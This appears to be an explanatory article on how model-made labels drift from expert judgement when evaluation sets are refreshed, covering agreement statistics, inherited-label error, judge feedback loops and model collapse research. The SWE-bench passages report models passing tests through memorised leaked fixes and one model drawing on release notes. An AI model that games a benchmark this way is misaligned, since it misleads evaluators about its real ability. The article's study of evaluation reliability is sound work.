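# Drift between model-made labels and expert judgement in regularly refreshed evaluation sets

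## Gold labels, silver labels and why test sets are refreshed

An evaluation set, also called a test set or a benchmark, is a collection of items that developers and researchers use to measure an AI system. Each item pairs some material (a question, a programming task, a chatbot's reply) with a reference, usually a label or an accepted answer. The score is the percentage of items on which the system's output matches the reference. If a reference is wrong, a correct output counts as a failure, and readers can't detect the error from the score alone.

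A hypothetical company keeps a set of 5,000 replies from its chatbot, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable under the company's written policy. It uses the set to track how often the chatbot misbehaves and to test the filters that should catch bad replies. Every quarter it refreshes the set, which means making a new version by adding, rewriting, relabelling or retiring items. Its experts have time to label a few hundred replies per refresh. A language model, called a judge, labels all 5,000.

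The company is invented, but real projects face the same shortage of experts. *ScienceBenchmark* (Zhang, Deriu and colleagues, 2023) tests systems that turn plain-language questions into database queries in astrophysics, cancer research and research policy. About 20 specialists produced 200 question-and-query pairs per field, and the language model GPT-3 then generated 1,065 to 2,061 more per field. Zhang and colleagues trained systems on the model's pairs and tested them on expert-written questions. A team that has to renew a test set every few months often cannot keep the two separate, so model-made material goes into the test itself.

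### Gold, silver and bronze

A gold label is a reference label that qualified experts have assigned, or have settled after disagreeing. A silver label comes from a model or another automatic procedure without full expert checking. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) places both on a scale with a third grade, bronze. It describes gold labels as close to 100% accurate but costly, and silver labels as occasionally noisy. Bronze labels, which come from dictionary lookups, rules of thumb or weak models, are fast to produce but much noisier.

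SynthAVE is a useful case of silver labelling because its makers, a team at Amazon, worked out how much error remained in the labels. The set holds 12,726 model-written product descriptions in four languages. Each is paired with a stated fact, such as that a laptop stand is silver, and labelled "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown" according to whether the text supports that fact. The procedure that generated the items also gave each one a first label. The team then ran 21 judges over the set (seven model families, three prompts each) and took the majority vote. The vote matched the first label for 88.9% of items, and the team accepted those labels without looking at the items. The remaining 1,416 items went to an expert.

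An expert audited 400 of the accepted items to estimate their error rate. The expert overturned none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed and 12 of the 300 (4.0%) on which they had split. Split votes made up 59.2% of the accepted items, so the error rate among accepted items is about 0.592 × 4.0% = 2.37%. Accepted items made up 88.9% of the whole set, so the error rate over the whole set is 0.889 × 2.37% = 2.1%. Label accuracy is therefore 97.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 96.7% to 99.0%. Scarinci and colleagues call the resulting labels silver.

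The 2.1% error estimate rests on the assumption that one expert was right about all 1,416 disputed items. It also counts six audited items that the expert marked "unsure" as correct; counting them as errors raises the estimate to 3.0%. Still, the estimate was 9.5% before the expert worked on the disputed items, so most of the improvement came from having the expert review the ninth of the set where the judges and the generator disagreed. The judges cost a total of $290.50, about two cents an item.

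### Why a set wears out

Careful labelling does not keep a test set useful for long. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of AI programming ability, was screened more carefully than most. In each item, a model must change the code of an open-source project to fix a real bug report, and hidden tests from the same project check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 candidate items, with three developers to an item. Any item that even one of the three marked as seriously underspecified or unfairly tested was discarded, and OpenAI took the final 500 from the rest.

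Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives leakage as one reason. The bug reports and their fixes are public, so they end up in training data, a risk OpenAI had pointed out at launch. To check the extent of the leakage, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per item. For some items, each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task text.

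Scores were also rising slowly, with the best result going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI asked engineers to re-examine 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the items. One test, for example, fails any solution that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description.

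OpenAI chose those 138 items because a model struggled with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate of the error rate for the whole set. But the 82 flawed items mean that at least 16% of the 500 are flawed, well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page had earlier estimated. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so at 80.9% better programming could raise the score only slightly. Leakage makes this worse, because a model that has memorised the original fix can pass a test that a sound but different solution fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on the software's release notes.

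OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best scores on its 731 public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The audit also included a small comparison of silver and gold labels. AI agents, with a researcher reviewing their findings, marked 200 tasks as broken, while experienced engineers, five to a task, marked 249. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published the findings of both audits without the labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, nobody outside the company can drop the faulty items and keep using the rest.

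A test set can also become outdated when people start to use the systems for something else, even if its answers are still secret and its scores still low. Zhang and colleagues tested database-query systems that had scored above 82% on Spider, an established set whose databases, many of them made by students, cover topics such as pets and concerts. The same systems scored between 25% and 60% on the scientific databases. Similarly, the chatbot company learns little from a set full of billing questions once customers begin to ask about medication.

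Refreshing the test set is the usual remedy for these problems, and it creates a steady demand for new items and labels, which models can supply more cheaply than experts. When model-made material from one version is used to build the next, errors can carry over. People often cite model collapse in support of this worry, meaning the loss of quality and of rare cases when models train repeatedly on model-made data.

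### Two ways to measure agreement

The plainest check on silver labels is to have experts label some of the same items and count the matches. The result is raw agreement, which some papers call exact match or accuracy:

pₒ = (items on which the silver and gold labels match) ÷ (items that have both labels)

When one label dominates, raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is. Suppose experts label 4,500 of the 5,000 replies harmless and 500 harmful. A broken judge that labels every reply harmless would agree with the experts 90% of the time but miss all 500 harmful replies.

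Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. It asks how often two labellers would match if each handed out labels at its own usual rates without looking at the items, and gives credit only for agreement beyond that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. It is the share of items to which the experts give a label times the share to which the judge gives the same label, summed over all labels. The experts call 90% of replies harmless and the broken judge calls 100% harmless, so pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Then κ = (0.9 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

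A working judge might catch 400 of the 500 harmful replies and wrongly flag 225 of the 4,500 harmless ones. Its raw agreement would be 93.5%, only 3.5 points higher than the broken judge's, but its kappa would be 0.68, compared with 0 for the broken judge.

Such gaps are common in published work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine, includes a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences, and found 85% raw agreement but a kappa of about 0.48. Some of that difference probably arises because their raw figure excludes items that the human experts called a tie. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is always better, the average gap was only about 10 points.

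The closest published study to the chatbot company's problem is *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), in which model judges labelled chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The researchers measured agreement with kappa because they expected one label to dominate. The three judges' kappas against the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. Values for single criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so an overall figure can hide a judge's poor agreement on one criterion.

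Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that kappa depends on how common each label is, and can fall towards zero when one label is rare even if the judge handles that label well. This is a serious problem for a set whose contents change. If only 2% of replies in a quarter are harmful, and the working judge from above keeps the same error rates, raw agreement rises slightly to 94.7% but kappa drops from 0.68 to 0.36. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful replies and the share of harmless replies that the judge labels correctly, which is 87.5% in both quarters. Norman and colleagues note that people who validate judges still rely mostly on raw agreement. When a study does report kappa, it is best read alongside the share of each label in the set.

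### Bias, drift and the three things that can move

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful, provided that it goes on making the same ones. If x is the true share of unacceptable replies, Collot and colleagues give the share y that a judge will report as

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of unacceptable replies that the judge catches, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. For the working judge these are 0.80 and 0.05. With x at 10%, y is 12.5%. The company's reported figure is 2.5 points too high, and if that holds every quarter it is a bias: a constant error, which the company can measure once and subtract.

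Biases like this often arise because the judge and the experts interpret the rules differently. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a model judge and a human agreed on 80.4% of 521 fields in bibliographic entries, with a kappa of 0.67. Of the 45 disagreements between the two most common labels, 44 went in the same direction. Much of this came from two kinds of field. In one, the human accepted the identifiers of a preprint and its published article as versions of the same work, but the judge did not. Excluding those two kinds of field raised kappa to 0.84.

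Drift is a change, over successive versions of the set, in how closely its labels match expert judgement or how well its items cover the range of cases they should. For labels, that means a change in the bias. Suppose the company replaces its judge with a newer model that still catches 80% of unacceptable replies but wrongly flags 8% of acceptable ones. The reported share of unacceptable replies rises from 12.5% to 15.2% on the same replies, and a manager reading the chart will conclude that the chatbot got worse.

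A change of items can shift the bias even when the judge stays the same. With the original judge and a true share of 20%, the formula gives a y of 20% because the misses and false alarms cancel out, so last quarter's 2.5-point correction is now wrong. Changing the items can also move the score itself substantially. When OpenAI filtered the original SWE-bench down to the Verified set, GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% to 33.2% with no change to the model.

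Changing judges is hard to avoid because providers retire old models, and a newer judge does not reliably agree more closely with experts. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found a kappa of 0.432 for GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025) and 0.376 for GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026). The newer model also scored lower on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, at 0.372 against 0.466.

The experts' own standard is the easiest of the three to forget, because everything else is measured against it. Experts disagree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.801 between human annotators over 1,994 items. The two SynthAVE annotators, who worked in neighbouring fields, agreed on 395 of 400 items, and three of their five disagreements arose because one read the stated value more broadly. A group's standard can also shift over time. Developers passed all 500 items of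 SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but engineers rejected at least 82 of them in 2026. The engineers may have applied a stricter rule, or the faults may have been easier to spot once strong models kept failing on the same tests. The published percentages are consistent with either explanation.

In an ordinary refresh, all three can change in the same week. The chatbot company adds 1,000 new replies, moves to this year's judge, and replaces two experts who have left. If raw agreement on the few hundred double-labelled replies then falls from 93.5% to 90%, the cause could be harder replies, a worse judge, or experts who are stricter about medical advice, and the company can't tell which from the agreement figure alone.

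## Choosing what each new version takes from the last

Before each refresh, the company has to decide what the new version will take from the old one. Each quarter, a model can rewrite either the original, expert-labelled replies or the replies in the latest version. A rewritten reply can keep the label of its seed item (the reply the model rewrote), or a judge can label it afresh. The company can keep the judge fixed or tune it on its own labels from past quarters.

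Label errors build up when each quarter starts from the previous quarter's model-made output. This happens when a model rewrites the latest version but the old labels are kept, and when a judge learns from its own labels. Other combinations also produce errors, but roughly the same number each quarter.

### Rewriting the originals or the latest version

If the model always rewrites the originals, every item is one rewrite away from a reply that an expert has read. A bad rewrite spoils one item in one version, and the next refresh replaces it. But the set stays close to its starting material. Replies about billing produce more replies about billing, and if the originals leak, every later version resembles text that models may have seen in training.

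Rewriting the latest version each time lets the set move further from the original. In *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* (2025), which makes tasks harder over successive rounds, the new tasks often differed so much from the old ones that they could count as independent problems. Some benchmarks need each version of a task to follow from the last, such as *EvoArena* (2026), which tests whether AI agents keep up with a changing environment. The goal stays the same, such as serving a web page on port 8080, while the deployment method or the permissions change. At each step, the builders also edit the reference solution and the tests, then check that the solution still works, so that each new version builds on a checked solution.

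A newer version is not always the better one to build on. *BenchMarker* (2026) looked for writing errors in multiple-choice tests and found that MMLU-Pro and GoldenSwag, which revise two older sets, had introduced new errors. In one MMLU-Pro question about how much an element's atomic number changes, the answer is "zero", but a model had supplied "does not change" as one of the wrong options, so anyone who uses the item as a seed starts with two correct answers.

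A team can also create new versions without seeds. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a test set for agents that operate mobile phones. Its makers set quotas for scenario, for complexity, and for interaction and risk, and a model writes queries to fill them. When the set becomes too easy, they change a few quotas, so they know exactly how the new version differs from the old. Experts check and refine every query. The chatbot company could not afford that for 5,000 replies a quarter, but it could still use the quotas.

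### Keeping the old labels

An inherited label requires no new labelling, and if the seed was gold, the label originally came from an expert. It becomes silver once a model changes the item, because no expert has checked it against the new text.

People seldom recheck inherited labels. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and searched for items on which stronger models were less likely to match the reference. GPT-5.4, summarising the judgements of several strong models, marked the reference as wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious items. Some errors came unchanged from older sets, such as the school mathematics collection GSM8K, and sometimes recurred across many generated variants.

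New labels do not remove every inherited fault. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition test, and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. They then examined six later sets that use new images but keep ImageNet's classes, some of which overlap or have misleading names. When two very different models gave an image the same label, it differed from the set's label in 4.8% to 14.8% of cases, compared with 2.0% to 5.3% on the relabelled ImageNet.

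Volkov and colleagues treat the gap as a lower bound on labelling errors in the later sets. This assumes that the models are equally reliable on both, which is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because they fool image classifiers. Still, new labels based on a faulty definition will repeat its fault, whether the definition is of a snake species or an "unacceptable" reply.

### How fast inherited labels go wrong

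Suppose there are only two labels, every label is correct at the start, and each refresh rewrites the items in the latest version but keeps their old labels. Let m be the probability that rewriting an item reverses its true label. For example, a reply might tell a user to double a dose, and the model might soften it to suggest asking a pharmacist, while the label remains "unacceptable".

After a rewrite, a label is wrong if it was right and the truth reversed, or if it was already wrong and the truth stayed put. With eₜ as the share of wrong labels after t rewrites,

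eₜ₊₁ = (1 − eₜ)m + eₜ(1 − m) = m + (1 − 2m)eₜ

Starting from e₀ = 0, the solution gives

agreement after t rewrites = (1 + (1 − 2m)ᵗ) ÷ 2

With m = 0.03, agreement is 97% after one rewrite, 89% after four and 80% after eight. With more rewrites it approaches 50%, no better than labelling by coin toss. If the model rewrites the originals each time, t is always 1 and agreement stays at 97%.

Expert relabelling slows the decline. If experts correct a random share g of the items after each rewrite, only the remaining 1 − g can keep a wrong label:

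eₜ₊₁ = (1 − g)(m + (1 − 2m)eₜ)

The error stops growing when eₜ₊₁ equals eₜ, at

e = (1 − g)m ÷ (1 − (1 − g)(1 − 2m))

For m = 0.03 this is about 17.5% when g = 0.10 and 7.6% when g = 0.25. The table gives agreement under each policy and for a fixed judge that labels every item afresh, using the error rates of the working judge described earlier.

| Policy | After 1 refresh | After 4 | After 8 | Long run |
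|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite originals, keep labels | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Rewrite latest version, keep labels | 97.0% | 89.0% | 80.5% | 50.0% |
| Same, experts relabel 10% | 97.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 82.5% |
| Same, experts relabel 25% | 97.8% | 94.3% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| Fixed judge labels afresh | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

Relabelling 10% of the set means 500 replies a quarter, about as many as the company's experts could manage. To keep agreement at 97% when each version is built from the last, they would have to relabel 48.5%, or about 2,400 replies. Building each version from the originals gives the same agreement without any relabelling.

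In practice, the size of m depends on the checks. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, had a model rewrite programming problems in chains of up to ten steps. Automatic checks ran the seed's reference solver on the examples in each rewrite and rejected any rewrite whose stated answers did not match the solver's output. Annotators then compared 480 accepted rewrites with their seeds and judged 20 (4.2%) unfaithful. The 4.2% is not a rate per step, because the chains varied in depth and the checks compared every rewrite with the seed's solver, however long the chain.

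Chatbot replies have no solver. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged whether rewritten scientific claims had kept their meaning. They saw a change in 4.7% to 32.7% of rewrites, depending on the researcher. Not every change of meaning reverses a label, so m would be lower than these figures, but the company's estimate of m will depend heavily on which expert it asks.

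### Where the formula fails

The formula treats both directions of error as equally likely. In a set where 10% of replies are unacceptable, that assumption would raise the true share to 26% after eight rewrites, because nine times as many replies start out acceptable and could become unacceptable. A model trained to be careful probably makes unacceptable replies acceptable more often than the reverse. Suppose each rewrite does this to 10% of the unacceptable replies and never makes an acceptable one unacceptable. After eight rewrites, 285 of the 500 replies labelled unacceptable are acceptable. Raw agreement is still 94.3%, but more than half of the "unacceptable" labels, which the company uses to test its filters, are wrong.

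For the formula to hold, errors must also be independent, and m must be the same for every item and step. If one reply in ten is borderline and reverses 30% of the time, while the others never reverse, the average m for the set is still 3%. Agreement then falls to 95% and stays there, because only the borderline labels become random. Agreement could also fall faster than the formula predicts if small wording changes, each harmless alone, add up over several rewrites. In all of these cases, agreement can be 97% after one rewrite, so the company would need expert labels on replies that have been rewritten several times to tell the cases apart.

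Some rewrites leave an item with no correct label. *ArenaBencher* (2025) reports a word problem that lost the time limit needed to solve it, even though the system had written down what the item should test and had a verifier. Quality can also fall and then recover. In *MetaBench-Harness* (2026), a model judge compared tasks with their seeds in each round. For a set of programming-contest problems, scores on one criterion collapsed in round 8 but later recovered, and by the end 70% of tasks passed all three criteria.

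The calculation with g assumes that experts choose items at random and are always right. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a test set of claims from AI-written research reports, drops both assumptions. Each version inherits its labels together with the reasons for them. When a new model disagrees with a label, it must submit evidence. An auditor compares that evidence with the stored reason and changes the label if the new case is better. The model receives a score only after this audit. PhD-level specialists labelling alone were right on 60.8% of hidden claims with known answers. After four rounds of auditing, accuracy on such claims was 90.9%.

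For the company, this means replacing g with the share of wrong labels that challenges reveal. If that share is one half, and auditors make no new mistakes, the error settles at 2.8% even though experts read only the disputed items. Auditing misses any error that the label and the challenger share, because nobody disputes it. The challengers became more capable from round to round, so the rise to 90.9% is not due to auditing alone.

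### Labelling afresh with a fixed judge

When a fixed judge labels each new item without seeing the old label, last quarter's labelling errors cannot carry over. Its agreement with experts depends only on its error rates and the current share of unacceptable replies, so the working judge's agreement stays at 93.5% as long as that share stays at 10%. Labels inherited from version to version agree with experts more often than this for the first two refreshes, but less often from the third, when their agreement falls to 91.5%.

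*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects for such a steady bias by including the judge's true- and false-positive rates, which can differ between groups of items, in the estimate of the score. A weakness of a fixed judge is that it keeps applying the policy it started with.

### Tuning the judge on its own labels

A company whose policy keeps changing has good reason to tune its judge. It gains 5,000 silver labels a quarter and only a few hundred gold ones, so silver labels are the obvious training data, but using them trains the judge on its own mistakes. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) shows when such a loop stays stable.

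In their setting, developers retrain a model each round on a growing pool of labels, some from humans and the rest from the previous model. They track one statistic, which for the company could be the share of replies that the judge calls unacceptable. Training is "consistently calibrated" if, for any set of training labels, the new model's figure differs from the figure in those labels by at most δ on average.

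If humans supply a share g of the new labels and the previous model has a bias b, the new labels carry (1 − g)b of that bias, and training adds at most δ. The bias stops growing when b = (1 − g)b + δ, which gives b = δ ÷ g. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias never exceeds this limit after any number of rounds, provided δ does not grow with the size of the pool and the kinds of item stay the same. (They write 1 ÷ g as (m + k) ÷ m, where m counts human labels and k counts model labels.) With δ at one percentage point, the limit is 10 points for g = 0.10 and 4 points for g = 0.25, but there is no limit without human labels.

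Much therefore depends on δ, and Taori and Hashimoto use an example to explain why it can be large. Suppose a set of photographs shows healthcare workers who could be nurses or doctors, and two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely label will label every one a nurse, and the next model will learn from those labels. A model that outputs "nurse" two thirds of the time would preserve the original proportion. A judge normally gives its most likely verdict. If experts reject one in three borderline replies about medication, a judge tuned on their labels may accept them all, and its successor will have hardly any rejections to learn from.

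Their experiments had mixed results:

- In an image set where half the pictures showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds with 80% model-made labels. Accuracy improved by 1.6 points over the same period, so a rising accuracy figure does not rule out a growing bias.
- In a set of everyday scenes, on categories where about 70% of the labels said "female", the first model said so 90% of the time. After 16 rounds the figure was 97% with 80% model-made labels, and 95% with half.
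- GPT-2, a small language model, completed sentences by searching for the likeliest text. The average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds, more than the bound allowed. With random sampling it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

The GPT-2 result is the most relevant to judges because they are also language models. Taori and Hashimoto attribute it to the lack of a calibration guarantee for such models, so the company could rely on δ ÷ g only if it measured δ for its own judge and rechecked it.

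Later theory suggests that a little self-training can help. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analysed linear regression in which each model learns only from its predecessor's predictions. Early refits can remove more noise than signal, but later ones erase real patterns, so the error falls and then rises. In their simplest model, with twice as many parameters as examples, a pattern 25 times as prominent as the background keeps 96% of its size at each refit, while one no more prominent than the background keeps half. If judges behave similarly, rules that apply to many replies would survive, and a rule about rare drug interactions would be among the first to fade.

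A fixed verifier outside the loop can stop the decline. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved for linear regression that when such a verifier filters the model's output before each retraining, the model converges on the verifier's own estimate. If that estimate is biased, early gains can reverse. If a fixed judge filtered a tuned judge's training labels, the tuned judge would thus tend towards the fixed judge's bias, and the company would again have a steady error.

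Real labels help too, but a small share may preserve little of the original difference between variables. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied a procedure that uses labels to pick out the relevant variables in a large dataset. With 10% real labels, the average gap between relevant and irrelevant variables eventually shrinks to a tenth of its original size. Whether the procedure can still detect a gap that small depends on the sample.

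A judge can also learn from old labels without any training, if the company pastes some into its prompt as examples. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a small judge, LLaMA-3.1-8B, four worked examples and had it accept or reject answers to questions about videos. When three of the four examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86.0% of answers on one dataset and 83.0% on another, compared with 56.5% and 63.5% for the human consensus. When three were rejections, it stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the consensus on both. Only one set of examples had three acceptances, and its mix of question types also differed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A check with single examples found an effect in the same direction.

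The chatbot company would have this problem by default. Nine in ten of its past labels are "acceptable", so 95% of random draws of four examples would contain at least three acceptances. A judge made more lenient by these examples would add more acceptances to the pool for the next quarter's draw. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the examples and averaging the results over several draws. The company could also take its examples only from gold labels.

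## What experiments on model collapse show

Model collapse arises from a loop in which each generation of a model trains on text or images that the previous generation produced. A judge tuned on its own labels is a small case of this loop. How much the models deteriorate depends mostly on whether the original data are kept. They deteriorate most when each generation's output replaces all earlier data, and much less, sometimes not at all, when the original data stay in the training set.

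### Why refitting loses variety

The simplest model that collapses is a Gaussian, the bell curve described by its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The process starts with a Gaussian of variance σ². Each round draws n values from the current Gaussian, uses their mean and variance to define the next one, and then discards the values.

Values lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the variance calculated this way, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate, tends to be slightly too small. On average it is 1 − 1/n times the variance of the curve that produced the values. After t generations,

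expected variance = σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, so the mean variance after 100 generations is about 37% of the original. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with large variances pull up the mean.

The usual correction is to divide the sum of squared distances by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance at σ², but the variance of the median run still falls to about 36% of σ² after 100 generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that even with this correction the variance tends to zero with probability 1. The mean's expected squared distance from its starting point grows by σ²/n per generation, so it reaches σ² after 100 generations and has no upper limit. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), which simulates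 the loop with the same n = 100, points out that each generation depends only on the one before. A run that has drifted therefore has no tendency to return to its starting values.

Rare cases can disappear much sooner. A kind of reply that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If the next model learns only from that sample, it will never produce that kind of reply, and neither will its successors. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Besides sampling, they attribute error to models that are too simple for the data and training procedures that do not find the best fit.

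### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on a language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words). From each block, the trained model generated the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. Each later model was trained on the dataset generated by the one before it. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

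The researchers measured each generation by its perplexity on real test text, which is lower the better a model predicts the text. Perplexity was 115 before any training on wikitext2. When the training set included no original data after the first generation, perplexity rose from 20 to 28, though the paper elsewhere gives 34 for the first trained model, so the starting point is unclear. In a second version, a random 10% of the original data was added to the training set in every generation, and performance fell only slightly. Models in the second version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

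Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with cathedrals, while the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations produced more passages that the original model would have rated as very likely, but also more that it would almost never have written. The models therefore lost variety while gaining new errors. Penalising repeated phrases did not help, as perplexity doubled.

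The experiment's design probably made the decline steeper. Each dataset replaced the last, and the models generated text using beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation. Taori and Hashimoto's GPT-2 test also used beam search.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, dispute whether the OPT experiment shows collapse. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The experiment shows collapse under a definition that counts the appearance of invented material, but not under one that requires error to grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, which authors often switched between without saying so. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. One team called this collapse because the error had increased,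 while a second team, looking at the same graph, said collapse had been avoided because the increase stopped.

In the Gaussian example, the distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit because the mean moves away from its original value, while the loss of variance adds only a bounded amount. A team that tracked only this distance and responded to a rise by adding more varied data would be addressing the wrong problem.

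### Keeping the original data

The strongest reply to the early experiments is that real developers keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping it makes a difference. They trained sequences of language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a dataset the same size as the original. When this dataset replaced the previous one, error on test stories rose from generation to generation for every model size and sampling setting, but when it was added to the earlier data, error stayed level or fell.

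Accumulating data also makes the dataset larger, which could itself reduce error. To test this, each generation in a control experiment trained on purely synthetic data, in the same amount as the accumulating models had. Error still rose, though more slowly. Dataset size therefore explains part of the benefit of accumulation, and keeping the original data explains the rest.

Linear regression, which predicts a number with a straight-line formula, shows why. Each fit picks up random noise from its training labels and passes it on through the labels it produces. Under replacement, every generation adds the same squared error, so the total after n generations is n times that of the first fit. Under accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/i of the pool at generation i, so its noise shifts the fit 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error as the first fit. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 +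 … never exceeds π²/6, the total stays below about 1.64 times the first fit's error. With a purely synthetic but growing dataset, each generation adds 1/i as much, and the total rises slowly without limit.

| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

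*Squared error in the linear model, as a multiple of the first fit's error (for accumulation, an upper bound).*

The Gaussian also stays stable when data accumulate. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that gives the long-run values for the corrected variance. With 100 values per generation, the expected variance settles at 98.4% of the original, and the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point settles at 1.6% of σ². Under replacement, that distance had reached 100% of σ² after 100 generations and was still growing. *Collapse or Thrive* confirmed in three settings, including the fine-tuning of language models, that replacing all real data leads to collapse.

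Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that, for generated photographs of faces, error kept rising under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. In a set of molecular structures, most of the damage from replacement came in the first generation, with little afterwards, so the decline does not always start slowly. They also cite an earlier experiment with a different kind of image model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

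The "real" data in the story experiment came from TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. Keeping this fixed starting set in the pool protected the later models, even though models had written it. Accumulation would therefore also preserve any mistakes in the starting set.

#### How much real data is enough

A King's College London announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (May 2026), reported that as little as one outside data point can prevent collapse "in all cases". The underlying paper, *Lost in Retraining* by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), supports a narrower claim. It studies exponential families, a group of simple statistical models that includes the Gaussian and similar models for counts and yes/no outcomes. When these models are repeatedly fitted by maximum likelihood to only their own output, they always collapse. Adding one outside data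 point in every generation can prevent this, depending on the model.

Preventing collapse in this sense means only that the spread of the output does not shrink to nothing. The paper's formula for the long run shows how weak the protection is. If m outside points enter per generation, the fitted values scatter about as widely as estimates from 2m data points, however many synthetic points there are. For a single share x, such as the share of replies that are unacceptable, this gives

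standard deviation = √(x(1 − x) ÷ (2m + 1))

Suppose x, the category's share of outside replies, is 10%. With one outside reply per generation, the category's share of the model's output would vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, and it would be below 1% nearly half the time. With 500 outside replies per generation, the standard deviation would be about one percentage point. One outside reply per generation is enough to keep the category from disappearing permanently, but hundreds are needed to keep its share roughly right.

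This is why other studies can find that much more real data is needed without contradicting Jangjoo and colleagues. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that the ratio of human to synthetic data must exceed a threshold for the fitted model to stay within a bounded distance of a stable point. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the largest safe share of synthetic data depends on the task. King's College London says that Jangjoo's team still has to test its principles on neural networks. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reports that nobody has yet seen model collapse in a deployed system.

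### Filtering with a verifier

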